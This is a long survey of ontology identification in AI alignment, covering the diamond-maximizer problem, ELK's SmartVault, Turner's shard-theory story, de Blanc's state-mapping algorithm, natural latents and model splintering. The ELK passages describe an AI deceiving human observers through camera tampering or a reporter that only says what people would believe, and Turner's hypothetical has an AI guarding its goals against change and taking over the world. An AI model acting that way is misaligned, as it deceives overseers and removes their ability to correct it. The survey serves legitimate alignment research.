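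Alternatively, the programmers could give the agent labelled pictures of diamonds and tell it to maximize whatever causes such pictures. This is close to Kripke and Putnam's account, in which samples fix what a word refers to, and it doesn't require a theory of diamond. But any picture has many causes, including the stone, the underground pressure that formed it, the light that reached the camera and the laws of physics.

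More varied pictures would rule out some of these candidates. Pictures of laboratory-grown diamonds would rule out the geological processes that form natural ones, and pictures taken under different lamps would rule out any particular lamp. The photographers are harder to rule out, because every picture exists because someone decided to photograph a diamond and label it.

Arbital also describes a stranger problem, named after the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. If the agent is advanced enough to reason about distant superintelligent beings, those beings could predictably decide to run many simulations of agents in exactly its position. The agent couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation, so the most probable cause of its pictures could be anything those beings chose. This is a little like AIXI-atomic's giant computer, but giving the agent a wider range of hypotheses wouldn't prevent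 it.

### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Suppose one of these methods works, and the agent has learned to look for nuclei with six protons. It then comes across carbon-14, which has six protons and eight neutrons. Carbon-14 forms the same kinds of bonds as ordinary carbon-12, but it is heavier and decays into nitrogen over thousands of years. The old goal doesn't determine whether a carbon-14 diamond counts, because the people who wrote it had never heard of neutrons. Chemists classify carbon-14 as carbon, which makes sense if we care about how atoms combine. Someone who wanted diamonds to last forever might classify it differently.

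Even "as much diamond as possible" becomes ambiguous, since it could mean the most atoms or the most mass. If all carbon atoms are alike, the two goals are equivalent. But a carbon-14 atom is about one-sixth heavier than a carbon-12 atom, so a machine that maximizes mass might prefer carbon-14 when a machine that counts atoms would not. The goal has split in much the same way as "total mass" did in relativity.

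This question matters little for diamonds, but Arbital argues that it does matter for chimpanzees. Suppose a machine's goal is to look after people, and everything it has met so far is either clearly a person or clearly not. It then learns that minds depend on brains and that brains have parts. To apply its goal in this new model, it needs a rule for which arrangements of parts make a person. Chimpanzees have a smaller frontal cortex than humans. They can plan and feel empathy, but they lack recursive language, the ability to embed phrases within other phrases. Any precise rule will determine how much the machine should care about them. We could know every fact about chimpanzee brains and still disagree about whether the rule was right.

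So utility rebinding isn't a purely technical problem, and neither is applying Lewis's rule to words like "person". Suppose the role of a person includes both empathy and language. Whether a chimpanzee comes near enough to filling that role depends on how much weight each gets, and whoever sets the weights is taking a moral position.

Arbital suggests that it may be possible to separate out a formal part of the problem. Researchers could work out how the goal should carry over if carbon had only one isotope, make sure that it covers at least carbon-12, and have the machine flag doubtful cases for its programmers. This seems sensible, since it would protect the clear cases while people thought about the others. (It also requires the machine to keep track of what a programmer is, even if it defined programmers as things that contain fundamental carbon atoms.)

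### Christiano's objection

In comments on Arbital's article, Christiano argued that the difficulty comes from the choice of example. Because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand and specify which part of it is diamond. He thought this approach was clearly a dead end for real values, for other reasons, and almost as clearly one for diamond.

The more serious proposals instead defined the desired behaviour in terms of the system's perceptions, and the system would have to learn from those perceptions how words correspond to an initially unknown world. It could therefore relearn what a programmer is under a new theory of physics, using the same mechanism by which it first learned this. Christiano thought it more likely that no separate step would be needed, because the system's beliefs about what "programmer" refers to would adjust along with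 its beliefs about physics.

Six months and several discussions later, Christiano still considered this a serious concern, and he reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently responded the same way. Christiano accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world was a real problem, but he found this a strange way to describe it.

The history of chemistry supports him to some extent. Chemists learned to use the word "carbon" from samples and experiments, and they still knew what the word referred to after physicists discovered the nucleus. AIXI-atomic fails because its programmers fixed the meaning of "carbon" so that no evidence could revise it, and a system that had learned the word need not share this flaw.

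But the objection assumes that the mechanism learned to track the right thing. Two mechanisms can agree on every example so far and disagree later, and running the wrong one again would only repeat the error. The best version of this reply comes partly from Christiano himself. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out a problem about a diamond in which nobody writes a definition of diamond. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and considers this closely related to ontology identification.

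The diamond is in a building called the SmartVault, and an AI operates the building's defences. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, forecasts what the camera will show after a sequence of actions. The AI then chooses a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, because it correctly forecasts what the camera will show. So the engineers train another part, the *reporter*, to use the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases where people are confident of the answer.

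At least two reporters would give perfect answers in training. A *direct translator* finds whatever in the predictor's model corresponds to the diamond and reports on that. For example, if the predictor keeps a record of what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points and reports whether the diamond is in the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. The two disagree only when the video would fool people. If the people who label the training cases make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator copies the mistake.

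The SmartVault system learns about diamonds from examples, much as Christiano's objection recommends, but it may still learn the wrong thing. In Lewis's terms, the training cases leave two candidates tied.

Christiano and colleagues looked for other properties that might favour the direct translator:

- **Simplicity.** A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, whereas a translator only needs to connect the human concepts to the predictor's model. But if the predictor represents the world as quantum fields and people think about rooms, the connections could be more complicated than the model of a person.
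- **Speed.** A translator can reuse the predictor's work, while a human simulator has to reason through the case again. This fails if the reasoning is fairly easy for a simulator, or if the predictor is so large that even looking things up in it takes a long time.
- **Dependence on one predictor.** A translator would give nonsense if engineers attached it to a predictor with a different internal layout, but a human simulator would work with any predictor that outputs a video. Unfortunately, a human simulator could also check for its own predictor and deliberately give nonsense with any other.

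They left speed open for further research, since with well-chosen training cases, translation might take much less computation than simulation. They wanted methods that work in the worst case, so their counterexamples show only that a method could fail, not that it usually would. They were unsure whether ontology identification made up 5 per cent or 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty. They thought a dramatic mismatch in physics was unlikely and worried more about messy models, whose workings might not correspond to human concepts at any level.

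Christiano is therefore right about what goes wrong in AIXI-atomic, but removing the hand-written definition doesn't remove the underlying difficulty. Researchers are still working out how to state that difficulty precisely. Friedl et al. (2026) proposed a formulation using causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions depend on what it observes and what it is trying to achieve.

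### Turner's learned concept of diamond

The alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks fairly ordinary training could produce an AI that makes diamonds. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) uses shard theory to tell a detailed hypothetical story of how this might happen. Filan (2023) describes shard theory as an approach to alignment that focuses on what AI training has in common with how people learn during their lives. A *shard* is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations, such as a tendency to approach a diamond when one is nearby.

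The AI in the story first learns to predict a large and varied dataset in which diamonds appear more often than usual. It also learns to imitate people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Turner expects it to form a concept of diamond similar to ours. This expectation depends partly on the *natural abstractions hypothesis*, the idea that very different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts.

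Trainers then reward the AI for approaching a diamond and penalize it for approaching other things, such as a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. They choose these cases so that the concept of diamond is the simplest way to tell which are rewarded. The tasks become harder, from walking to a diamond, to winning simulated games of chess, to solving difficult mazes, but the AI always finds a diamond at the end. Once it can understand and modify itself, it protects its interest in diamonds, because it predicts that losing that interest would lead to fewer diamonds. It then takes over the world and kills everyone. Turner accepts this outcome for the sake of the example, because he is asking only whether the AI would go on making diamonds.

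The AI in this story steers towards *prototypical* diamonds, so nobody has to define diamond. The more strongly something fits the AI's concept, the more it affects what the AI does. This is closer to Lewis's rule than AIXI-atomic is, because fit can be a matter of degree. It also makes carbon-14 less of a problem. An AI trying to make plenty of diamonds can make clear examples and ignore the doubtful ones, whereas a maximizer has to decide whether the doubtful ones count, in case they take fewer resources to make. Turner added a note in December 2022 stressing that the story isn't about a maximizer, and that training an agent to optimize a single quantity such as diamond seems extremely hard and unnatural.

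Turner's answer to the problem of the two reporters relies on timing. He expects the AI to become interested in diamonds before it knows anything about its training process, so at that stage it can't be approaching diamonds merely to get a reward. He also thinks that a few mistaken rewards would do little harm. This is plausible, but an AI that has already learned from a lot of human data might have a concept of "what people take to be a diamond" from the start. Trainers who judge by eye would reward the AI for pursuing that just as often as for pursuing diamonds.

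A commenter on the post questioned whether what an AI learns early would last. Each training step changes a very large network only slightly, and the commenter suspected that training strengthens all the patterns that would have helped, not just those that developed first. If so, an early interest in diamonds would have less of an advantage over competing patterns. The commenter was very uncertain, partly because larger networks usually train on more data.

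Another critic expected the training to produce a jumble of related interests, such as glittering things, stones cut in a certain style and being close to diamonds. An AI that reflected on its goals would have to reconcile these, and might end up with a goal that has little to do with diamond. The critic added that the original problem was meant to teach researchers how to aim a mind at a definite target, and that building an AI which makes some diamonds among other things wouldn't teach them this. Turner replied that stray interests were a serious worry but probably manageable. He also argued that an AI with a strong interest in diamonds would reject any new goal that it expected to produce none. They disagree partly about which problem is worth solving and partly about whether an interest in diamonds would survive reflection. Nobody has run an experiment that could settle the second question.

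Turner lists a change of ontology among his open questions. Suppose the AI first represents itself as a robot in a room, then realizes that it is a program running on many computers in a server farm. Its interest in being *near* diamonds might no longer apply to anything. Its concept of diamond could stay the same, and the problem would come from "near", one of the words whose meaning was taken for granted in training.

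### The remedies and Lewis's six tasks

The table compares the remedies with the six tasks in a search for the nearest realizer. Christiano's suggestion has no column because it amounts to rerunning whichever method worked the first time.

| Task | Readable hypotheses | Structural description | Causes of labelled pictures | Turner's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the role | No | Yes | No, samples take its place | No, rewarded examples take its place |
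| Hold the other vocabulary fixed | Only the format of the model | Assumes this for "consists of", "near" and "shared" | Assumes this for "cause" | Open question for "near" |
| Produce candidates | Yes, as a list of categories | Yes, by searching the model | Yes, by tracing causes | Yes, by learning concepts from data |
| Measure closeness | No | No, things either match or don't | Only by how probable each cause is | Yes, by how strongly the concept responds |
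| Apply a threshold | No | Requires an exact match | No | No |
| Check uniqueness | No | Leaves ties to the programmers | Leaves ties to the programmers | Tries to rule out rivals during training |

Only Turner's training has a graded measure of fit. The measure's accuracy depends on the concept the AI happens to learn, so a convincing fake could score higher than a rough natural diamond. The structural description is the only remedy that states the role explicitly, so it is the easiest for people to inspect and correct. But the agent must still find what "shared" and "consists of" correspond to in a model that may describe the world in entirely different terms.

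## Translating a goal by matching the structure of two world-models

One way to find such correspondences is to compare the two models as wholes. If a state in the new model leads to other states and produces observations in much the same way as a state in the old model, the two probably represent the same thing. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) turns this idea into an algorithm. Peter de Blanc wrote it at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. An agent faces what he calls an *ontological crisis* when it replaces its ontology and finds that its goal is no longer well defined. His example is a machine built to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its makers defined temperature by the movement of atoms, but the machine then adopts a quantum model that may not mention atoms.

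Lewis left nearness undefined. De Blanc's algorithm gives it a number, at least for one simple type of model.

### De Blanc's maps between states

The algorithm applies to *finite state models*, which have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent sends out a *motor symbol*, such as "move left". The model then enters a new state, with probabilities that depend on the previous state and the action. A matrix T*ˣ* lists these probabilities for each action *x*. Finally the agent receives a *sensor symbol*, with probabilities that depend only on the new state and are listed in a matrix A.

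Let O₀ be the old model and O₁ the new one. The goal is a function U that assigns a number to each state of O₀. De Blanc looks for two maps between the models. The map φ translates each state of the new model into a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The map φ⁻¹ goes the other way, though it need not be an exact inverse of φ. He wants the maps to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the labels of their states. If the two models have nearly the same structure, the maps should match their states nearly one to one.

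To test a pair of maps, we can start from a state in the new model, translate it into the old model with φ, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will sense. De Blanc measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

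D(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*i*) log [*p*(*i*)/*q*(*i*)]

Here *p* is the true distribution and *q* the approximation. The divergence is zero when they are the same, and it is large when *q* gives a low probability to something that is likely under *p*. For two matrices, he adds up the divergences of their columns. The algorithm searches for the maps that minimize

Σ*ₓ* D(T₁*ˣ*‖φ⁻¹T₀*ˣ*φ) + Σ*ₓ* D(T₀*ˣ*‖φT₁*ˣ*φ⁻¹) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹)

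(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which would give the matrices the wrong sizes. The version above follows his explanation in words.)

The new goal is then U∘φ, which gives each new state the average value of the old states it translates into, weighted by their probabilities. De Blanc suggested that, before turning the agent on, programmers could write a goal for one ontology they understand and have the algorithm translate it into every other ontology the agent might come to accept.

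He tried this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, and it can move left or right. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step, a method known as hill-climbing. It got stuck in several different places, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

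| Square in the new corridor | Square in the old corridor | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

So the agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc thought stopping one square short was barely defensible, since the corridor is longer than the agent believed.

The translation is much rougher in the middle. In the new model, moving right from square 3 takes the agent to square 4. Predicting the same move through the old model, using de Blanc's figures, gives a probability of only 0.36 for square 4, 0.50 for the far end and 0.14 for not moving. This did no harm because the goal was about the end of the corridor. If the goal had been old square 3, the new values would have been 0.496 for square 3 and 1 for square 4, so the agent would have gone to square 4. The goal would then have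 meant "second from the right" rather than "third from the left" without anyone choosing that reading, though it may be a sensible one.

Averaging also limits what the new goal can express, because two new states that translate into the same old state always have the same value. If the old model had only "carbon", for example, then carbon-12 and carbon-14 are worth the same. A distinction that appears only in the new model can therefore never matter to the agent, which is a reasonable default for diamonds but a questionable one for chimpanzees.

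De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large ontologies. He hoped others would extend it to continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors or motors are replaced.

### Two states that can change places

A more basic difficulty appears in a much smaller case than the corridor. Suppose a cat in a closed room is either content or distressed, and each minute it has a 0.1 chance of switching to the other state. Content is worth 1 and distressed is worth 0. The agent can only wait, and it always sees the same closed door. Its new model also has two states, P and Q, which switch in the same way.

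If we match content with P and distressed with Q, every term of de Blanc's formula is zero, so the fit is perfect. The same is true if we swap P and Q. The first map makes P worth 1 and Q worth 0, and the second reverses these values. One of the maps therefore gives the agent the opposite of its original goal, and the formula provides no reason to prefer either.

The algorithm also wouldn't settle on a compromise between the two perfect fits. A map that translates P and Q each into an even mixture of content and distressed would give both a value of 0.5, but its total divergence is about 2.1 bits. Hill-climbing would therefore tend to move away from it towards one of the perfect fits, and the starting point would determine which one.

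Small differences between the states break the tie, but sometimes in favor of the wrong match. Suppose that in the old model contentment ends with probability 0.10 per minute and distress with probability 0.11, but the true figures are the other way round. If the new model has the correct figures, matching each state to its true counterpart gives a small positive divergence, while swapping the two gives none. The method therefore chooses the swap, so an error of one percentage point in the old model reverses the goal.

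This is closely related to an old objection in philosophy. Bertrand Russell held that our knowledge of the external world is purely structural, a claim that Demopoulos and Friedman place at the heart of his book *The Analysis of Matter*. In 1928 Max Newman replied that such knowledge would be almost empty. If someone tells us only that some relation puts five stones in order, we could have worked that out from the number of stones, because any list of them gives such a relation.

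*Ramsey equivalence* (2017) gives the formal version. If we replace every predicate in a theory with a variable, the resulting Ramsey sentence can constrain at most how many things there are. If we keep some predicates, such as those for observable properties, it also constrains how those properties could be distributed, but places no further constraint on the properties we replaced. Newman considered counting only "important" relations and ignoring contrived ones, but rejected this repair because the distinction between important and trivial relations isn't itself structural. Lewis's preference for natural properties is a distinction of this kind, so anyone who builds it into a machine has to supply it from outside the two models.

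Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the objection. On the first, structural knowledge is only knowledge of how many things exist. On the second, we know a great deal about how things are related but not which things they are. The cat example fits the second reading, because the agent knows every probability in both models, which is far from trivial, but not which state is the pleasant one.

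Lewis avoided the problem by requiring the old words to keep their meanings. In de Blanc's algorithm, the motor and sensor symbols play the role of the old words, since he assumes that the agent's body fixes them and that they are the same in both models. The corridor example depends on this assumption. If we turn the corridor round and swap "left" and "right" in both the movements and the sights, its structure stays the same, so the agent can tell the two ends apart only because "move right" still means what it did before.

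The cat becomes easy to match too if the agent has a microphone. Suppose it hears purring with probability 0.9 when the cat is content and 0.1 when it is distressed, and the new model gives the same probabilities for P and Q respectively. The wrong match now has a divergence of about 10 bits, and the right one still has none. But these fixed symbols are a very small vocabulary. If differences between the things an agent is supposed to care about don't affect its sensors, only structure can distinguish them, and it may not be enough.

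### Natural latents

De Blanc starts with two particular models and looks for a translation between them. In *Natural Latents* (2025), the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell instead start with one concept and ask whether it will have a translation in every model that makes the same predictions. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains these observations with a *latent variable*, a quantity that appears in a model but isn't observed directly. Alice's latent may be quite different from Bob's.

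They define two conditions that a latent Λ might satisfy:

- **Mediation.** Once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂|Λ) = P(X₁|Λ) × P(X₂|Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either observation is enough to determine Λ. In symbols, H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0, where H is entropy, the average amount of uncertainty that remains, measured in bits.

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is very nearly a natural latent. We can measure it accurately in any small part of the container, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about the motion of the molecules in one part by studying the detailed motion of those in a distant part.

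Suppose Alice's latent and Bob's both satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure of recovering her latent from Bob's, whatever his may be, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. Because Bob's latent satisfies mediation, it must contain any information that X₁ and X₂ share. If Alice's latent can be read off either observation alone, it is part of that shared information, so Bob's latent contains it. Conversely, Bob might use X₁ as his latent, since it trivially satisfies mediation. Alice can then recover her latent from his only if X₁ determines it, and the same goes for X₂.

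In a card game, for example, a dealer tosses a coin to choose between red-backed and blue-backed cards, then draws a card from each of two shuffled packs of that colour. Call the first card X₁ and the second X₂. The colour of the backs is a natural latent, because either card reveals it and the faces are otherwise unrelated. If Alice's variable is the colour and Bob's is the first card, she can recover the colour from his variable. The guarantee fails if they exchange variables, because a red back doesn't reveal that the first card was the seven of hearts.

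The theorem also holds approximately. If each observation alone leaves ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, and Bob's latent satisfies mediation exactly, then Bob's latent leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about hers. For example, suppose witnesses report the result of a hidden coin toss, and each is independently right 90 per cent of the time. If X₁ and X₂ are single reports, each leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the toss. The bound is then 0.94 bits, which is nearly useless because the toss contains only one bit. If X₁ and X₂ each consist of nine witnesses' reports, each leaves about 0.005 bits, and the bound falls to about 0.01. In an example from the paper, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side that was, so the bound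 is about 0.12 bits.

In the cat example, the closed door looks the same whatever state the cat is in, so the observations leave a full bit of uncertainty about that state and redundancy fails. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee, which is better than a confident answer that may be backwards.

A looser condition allows a latent to contain random noise. It is easier to look for in data because it only requires that each of three variables mediate between the other two. The post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* was meant to show that wherever a noisy natural latent exists, there is also one that the observations determine, with errors of a similar size. One step of the proof was invalid, and a new proof appeared in August 2026.

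Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee is only that a translation exists. It doesn't provide a way to find the translation or ensure that it is simple enough to use. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂, which is another case of holding some vocabulary fixed.

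A more serious limit is that the guarantee covers only the observations on which the two agents agree. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether their concepts are likely to survive in future theories. But suppose someone in 1850 measured the mass of a vase by weighing it in the morning and again in the evening. Those measurements cannot distinguish rest mass from relativistic mass, so the two are equally good natural latents. A Newtonian could have used the theorem to conclude that later physicists would be able to recover the vase's mass from their own theory, but not to determine which of the two quantities "mass" would refer to in a particle accelerator.

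### Whether "good" meets the conditions

We can apply Wentworth and Lorell's conditions to moral concepts, though they don't do so themselves. Redundancy is the condition that matters here, because they prove that any latent satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. If we could tell whether an act was good from either half of the evidence about it, Bob's model would contain the answer even if he had no word for goodness.

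Some concepts used in moral judgements come fairly close. Severe pain usually shows in a person's face, movements, heart rate and speech, and any two of these could serve as X₁ and X₂. But whether an act was *good* often depends on a single fact that leaves few traces. Two surgeons may perform the same operation with the same skill and result, though only one patient agreed to it. The only difference may be a signature on a form. Someone who saw everything except the form could not tell which operation was wrong, so redundancy fails.

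Opinions about what is good satisfy the conditions much better. Suppose we ask 2,000 randomly chosen people whether they approve of eating meat, and split them into two groups of 1,000. If 62 per cent of the population approves, the approval rate in each group will be within about three percentage points of that. Once we know the overall rate, we learn almost nothing more about one group's answers from the other's. The approval rate is therefore an approximate natural latent. But two people who agree that 62 per cent approve of eating meat can still disagree about whether it is wrong. An agent that searched these answers for a natural latent to call "good" would probably pick the approval rate, and so mistake popularity for goodness.

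### The ontology mismatch in eliciting latent knowledge

The SmartVault has the same problem, since its reporter may learn what people would believe about the diamond instead of where the diamond is. In the simplest version that Christiano and colleagues consider, the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which have a node for each fact, like Arbital's causal models. The direct translator is then a map much like de Blanc's φ, because it calculates the value of each node in the human network from nodes in the predictor's.

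They first tried to separate it from the human simulator by collecting better training data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that people could discover. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that simulates this observer would answer wrongly and be penalized in training. A reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100 flaws would answer correctly, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

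AI assistants could help people learn the missing physics. However, training a network to make predictions may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process that also produces human understanding, so people might never catch up. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagined that people could skip the research and adopt whichever model of the world predicts best. The ontology mismatch appears here because the best model may have no node for "diamond" or "robber", and people who reasoned with it could label only the images themselves. An AI might similarly predict the future of a society from principles about the spread of ideas, without representing what any individual wants.

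They were still fairly hopeful that people would recognize the right translation if they saw it. They compared the situation to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our own universe, and a program that displays it. Once someone found the right match between the code and everyday objects, it might be obvious that it was right. But they wanted to say *how* people would recognize it, and a structural test seems to be the wrong way to do that. If we check whether the reporter's answers fit together the way people expect facts about vaults and diamonds to, the human simulator passes easily, because it gets its answers from the human model. The direct translator may do worse, since it sometimes has to report things that the human model makes very unlikely.

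Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* includes a counterexample to another proposal, which is to reward reporters whose answers depend closely on the predictor's internal state. A reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many possible worlds that would explain the video. Its answers would be detailed, varied and consistent with everything people can see, but unrelated to what the predictor represents. Newman's objection applies here too, because some story nearly always satisfies the description.

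Another proposal relies on the order in which the predictor calculates things. It produces the predicted video last, so a reporter that uses the video can't answer until then, while a translator can answer as soon as the facts about the diamond are available. Engineers could therefore penalize reporters that rely on late stages. But suppose a robber tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, though it may still be stolen. A reporter that stops at the first sign of either fact will answer "safe" before the predictor has determined whether the diamond is stolen.

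Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. This makes the problem easier to study, but even a full solution might not help much with the term "good", where the disputed cases are often the ones that matter.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) has since introduced a method for translating a language model's internal states directly into sentences without examples of correct explanations. A plausible explanation could still be wrong, so such methods need a test that doesn't depend on whether people find the result convincing.

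### Evidence from separately trained networks

All of these translations would be easier if the natural abstractions hypothesis were true and different learners ended up with similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell think they mostly do. They point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if the babies hadn't already narrowed down what it might refer to.

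Experiments on neural networks address a related claim, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes it, networks represent things more similarly as they get larger, even if one learns from pictures and another from text, which would suggest that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026), which studies approximate matches between machines, similar to the matches de Blanc uses, mentions two possible reasons for this convergence. Training may favour simple representations, and the more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations will work.

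The results depend heavily on how researchers measure similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It used centred kernel alignment, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when two networks arrange the same inputs in similar patterns. The trained models scored 0.612, but models with random parameters, which had learned nothing, scored 0.864. The trained models' score is therefore not good evidence of shared concepts. Much of the similarity must come from the networks' common design, and training made them less alike. The paper's explanation is that language models represent their inputs in a shared way but reason about them differently. It compares them to mammals, whose brains detect edges in similar ways but plan and act very differently.

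This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out shared concepts. A single score for the whole arrangement could fall during training even if the networks were all learning to pick out the same objects. A different measure, mutual nearest neighbours, takes one item at a time and counts how many of the items closest to it in one network are also among the closest in another. If six of the ten items nearest to "wolf" are the same in both networks, the score for "wolf" is 0.6. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that this local agreement remains robust. Its own experiments measure agreement in relations separately from agreement in exact distances, both among close neighbours and across the whole set. The subtitle, *Structure over Geometry*, summarises the main result, and the paper found the same pattern when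 comparing networks for video and text.

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) provides the most direct test of structural matching, using brain scans of people looking at images. The researchers built a separate representation for each person, then looked for a rotation that would turn one person's representation into another's. They did not tell the algorithm which scans belonged to the same image, and the people did not need to have seen the same images. They report recovering a shared space this way. So structure alone can sometimes be enough, presumably because real experience has few perfect symmetries like that of the content and distressed cat. But human brains share a common design, as the language models do, so success between two people doesn't tell us much about success between a person and a machine.

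None of these networks is very close to de Blanc's models, which predict the effects of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes that case as largely unexplored and proposes to study it with nearest neighbours and with *stitching*, in which researchers connect part of one network to part of another and see whether the combination still works. Stitching is the more demanding test because it checks whether one network can use what the other has learned.

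### Which of the six tasks these methods perform

De Blanc's algorithm performs two of Lewis's tasks quite fully. It produces candidates, since any state or mixture of states in the new model can correspond to an old one, and it measures how closely they fit. The role a candidate has to fill is the whole old model, so every part of that model counts towards the score, even parts unrelated to the goal. A programmer cannot mark some claims about the cat's happiness as more important than others. The algorithm also assumes a fixed vocabulary of sensor and motor symbols.

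The method has no threshold for rejecting a translation. Some map always has the lowest divergence, so an agent whose goal was to produce phlogiston would get a translated goal as readily as one whose goal was to produce carbon. Designers could tell the agent to stop if the lowest divergence was too high. But that number covers the whole model, so it mostly reflects how much the agent's physics has changed, not whether a particular term still refers to anything.

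The algorithm also doesn't check for ties, but a check would be fairly easy to add, at least for small models. Designers could run the search many times, keep every map that fits about equally well, and compare the values they assign. If all the maps make the right end of the corridor the best place to stand, it doesn't matter that they differ about the middle. But if they differ on whether the cat should be content, the agent should not act on any of them.

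Natural latents do better on uniqueness, because any two natural latents for the same pair of observations determine each other. The permitted error ε also works as a threshold, although someone has to choose it. But the conditions don't specify a role, so we can't use them to work out which natural latent a word like "good" was supposed to name. For the SmartVault's reporter, labelled examples replace the role, but the translator and the simulator fit those examples equally well, and nobody has found a way to break the tie.

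## Model splintering and the refactoring of a reward function

De Blanc's algorithm always returns a translated goal, even if the old goal has several reasonable translations or none. Stuart Armstrong's formalism addresses the prior question of whether a better model leaves the old reward function with a single reasonable continuation. Armstrong developed its mathematics in a short sequence of posts on what he called *generalised models*. The first post is about *model splintering*, which happens when a better model leaves an old feature or reward function with several natural continuations that conflict.

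### Features, environments and probabilities

A model has three parts:

M = {F, E, Q}

F is the set of features. E is the set of *environments*, the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to work. Q is a probability distribution, where Q(E₁|E₂) is the probability that the environment is in the set E₁ given that it is in the set E₂. In Newtonian mechanics, for example, the features include mass, velocity and distance, and E contains only situations where relativistic and quantum effects make little difference.

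Armstrong wanted a single definition to cover AIXI, causal models, Newtonian mechanics and general relativity. These make very different kinds of prediction. AIXI predicts future observations, while general relativity constrains the shape of space-time. But in all of them, knowing some facts restricts what the others can be, and Q expresses that restriction. Q need not cover every question. The ideal gas law gives the temperature of a gas if we know its pressure, volume and amount, but it gives no probability for the pressure if we know only the volume.

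The features have no built-in meaning. Each one is a label with a set of possible values, so "temperature" and "frequency of light" are formally the same set, the positive numbers. Q narrows down what the features could stand for. If it relates four features as the gas law relates pressure, volume, temperature and amount, few other sets of four quantities will fit. Armstrong thinks this does much to give the features a meaning. Newman's objection is a reason for caution, since the agent in the example of the content or distressed cat also knew all the right probabilities.

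A *refinement* of M is another model, M* = {F*, E*, Q*}, that covers everything M covered and is at least as good by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. To compare the two, we need to know which new environments correspond to which old ones. A map *q* provides this, by taking part of E*, called E*₀, onto E:

*q*: E*₀ → E

"Onto" means that every old environment has at least one counterpart in the new model, and it may have many. Let *q*⁻¹(E₁) be the set of all the counterparts of the environments in E₁. The new model's predictions about the old environments are then

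Q*₀(E₁|E₂) = Q*(*q*⁻¹(E₁)|*q*⁻¹(E₂))

and M* is a refinement of M if Q*₀ is at least as good as Q.

### Two gas laws

Armstrong illustrates refinement with gases. The features of the old model are pressure P, volume V, temperature T and amount *n*, and Q is the ideal gas law:

PV = *nk*T

where *k* is the same constant for every gas. The new model adds *b*, the volume that one mole of the molecules themselves takes up, and replaces the old law with the van der Waals equation:

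(P + *an*²/V²)(V − *nb*) = *nk*T

(The equation also requires *a*, which measures how strongly the molecules attract each other, though Armstrong mentions only *b*.) The map *q* discards the new features, so the old environment "one mole of gas at 27°C in 25 litres" has several counterparts, including one mole of helium and one mole of carbon dioxide.

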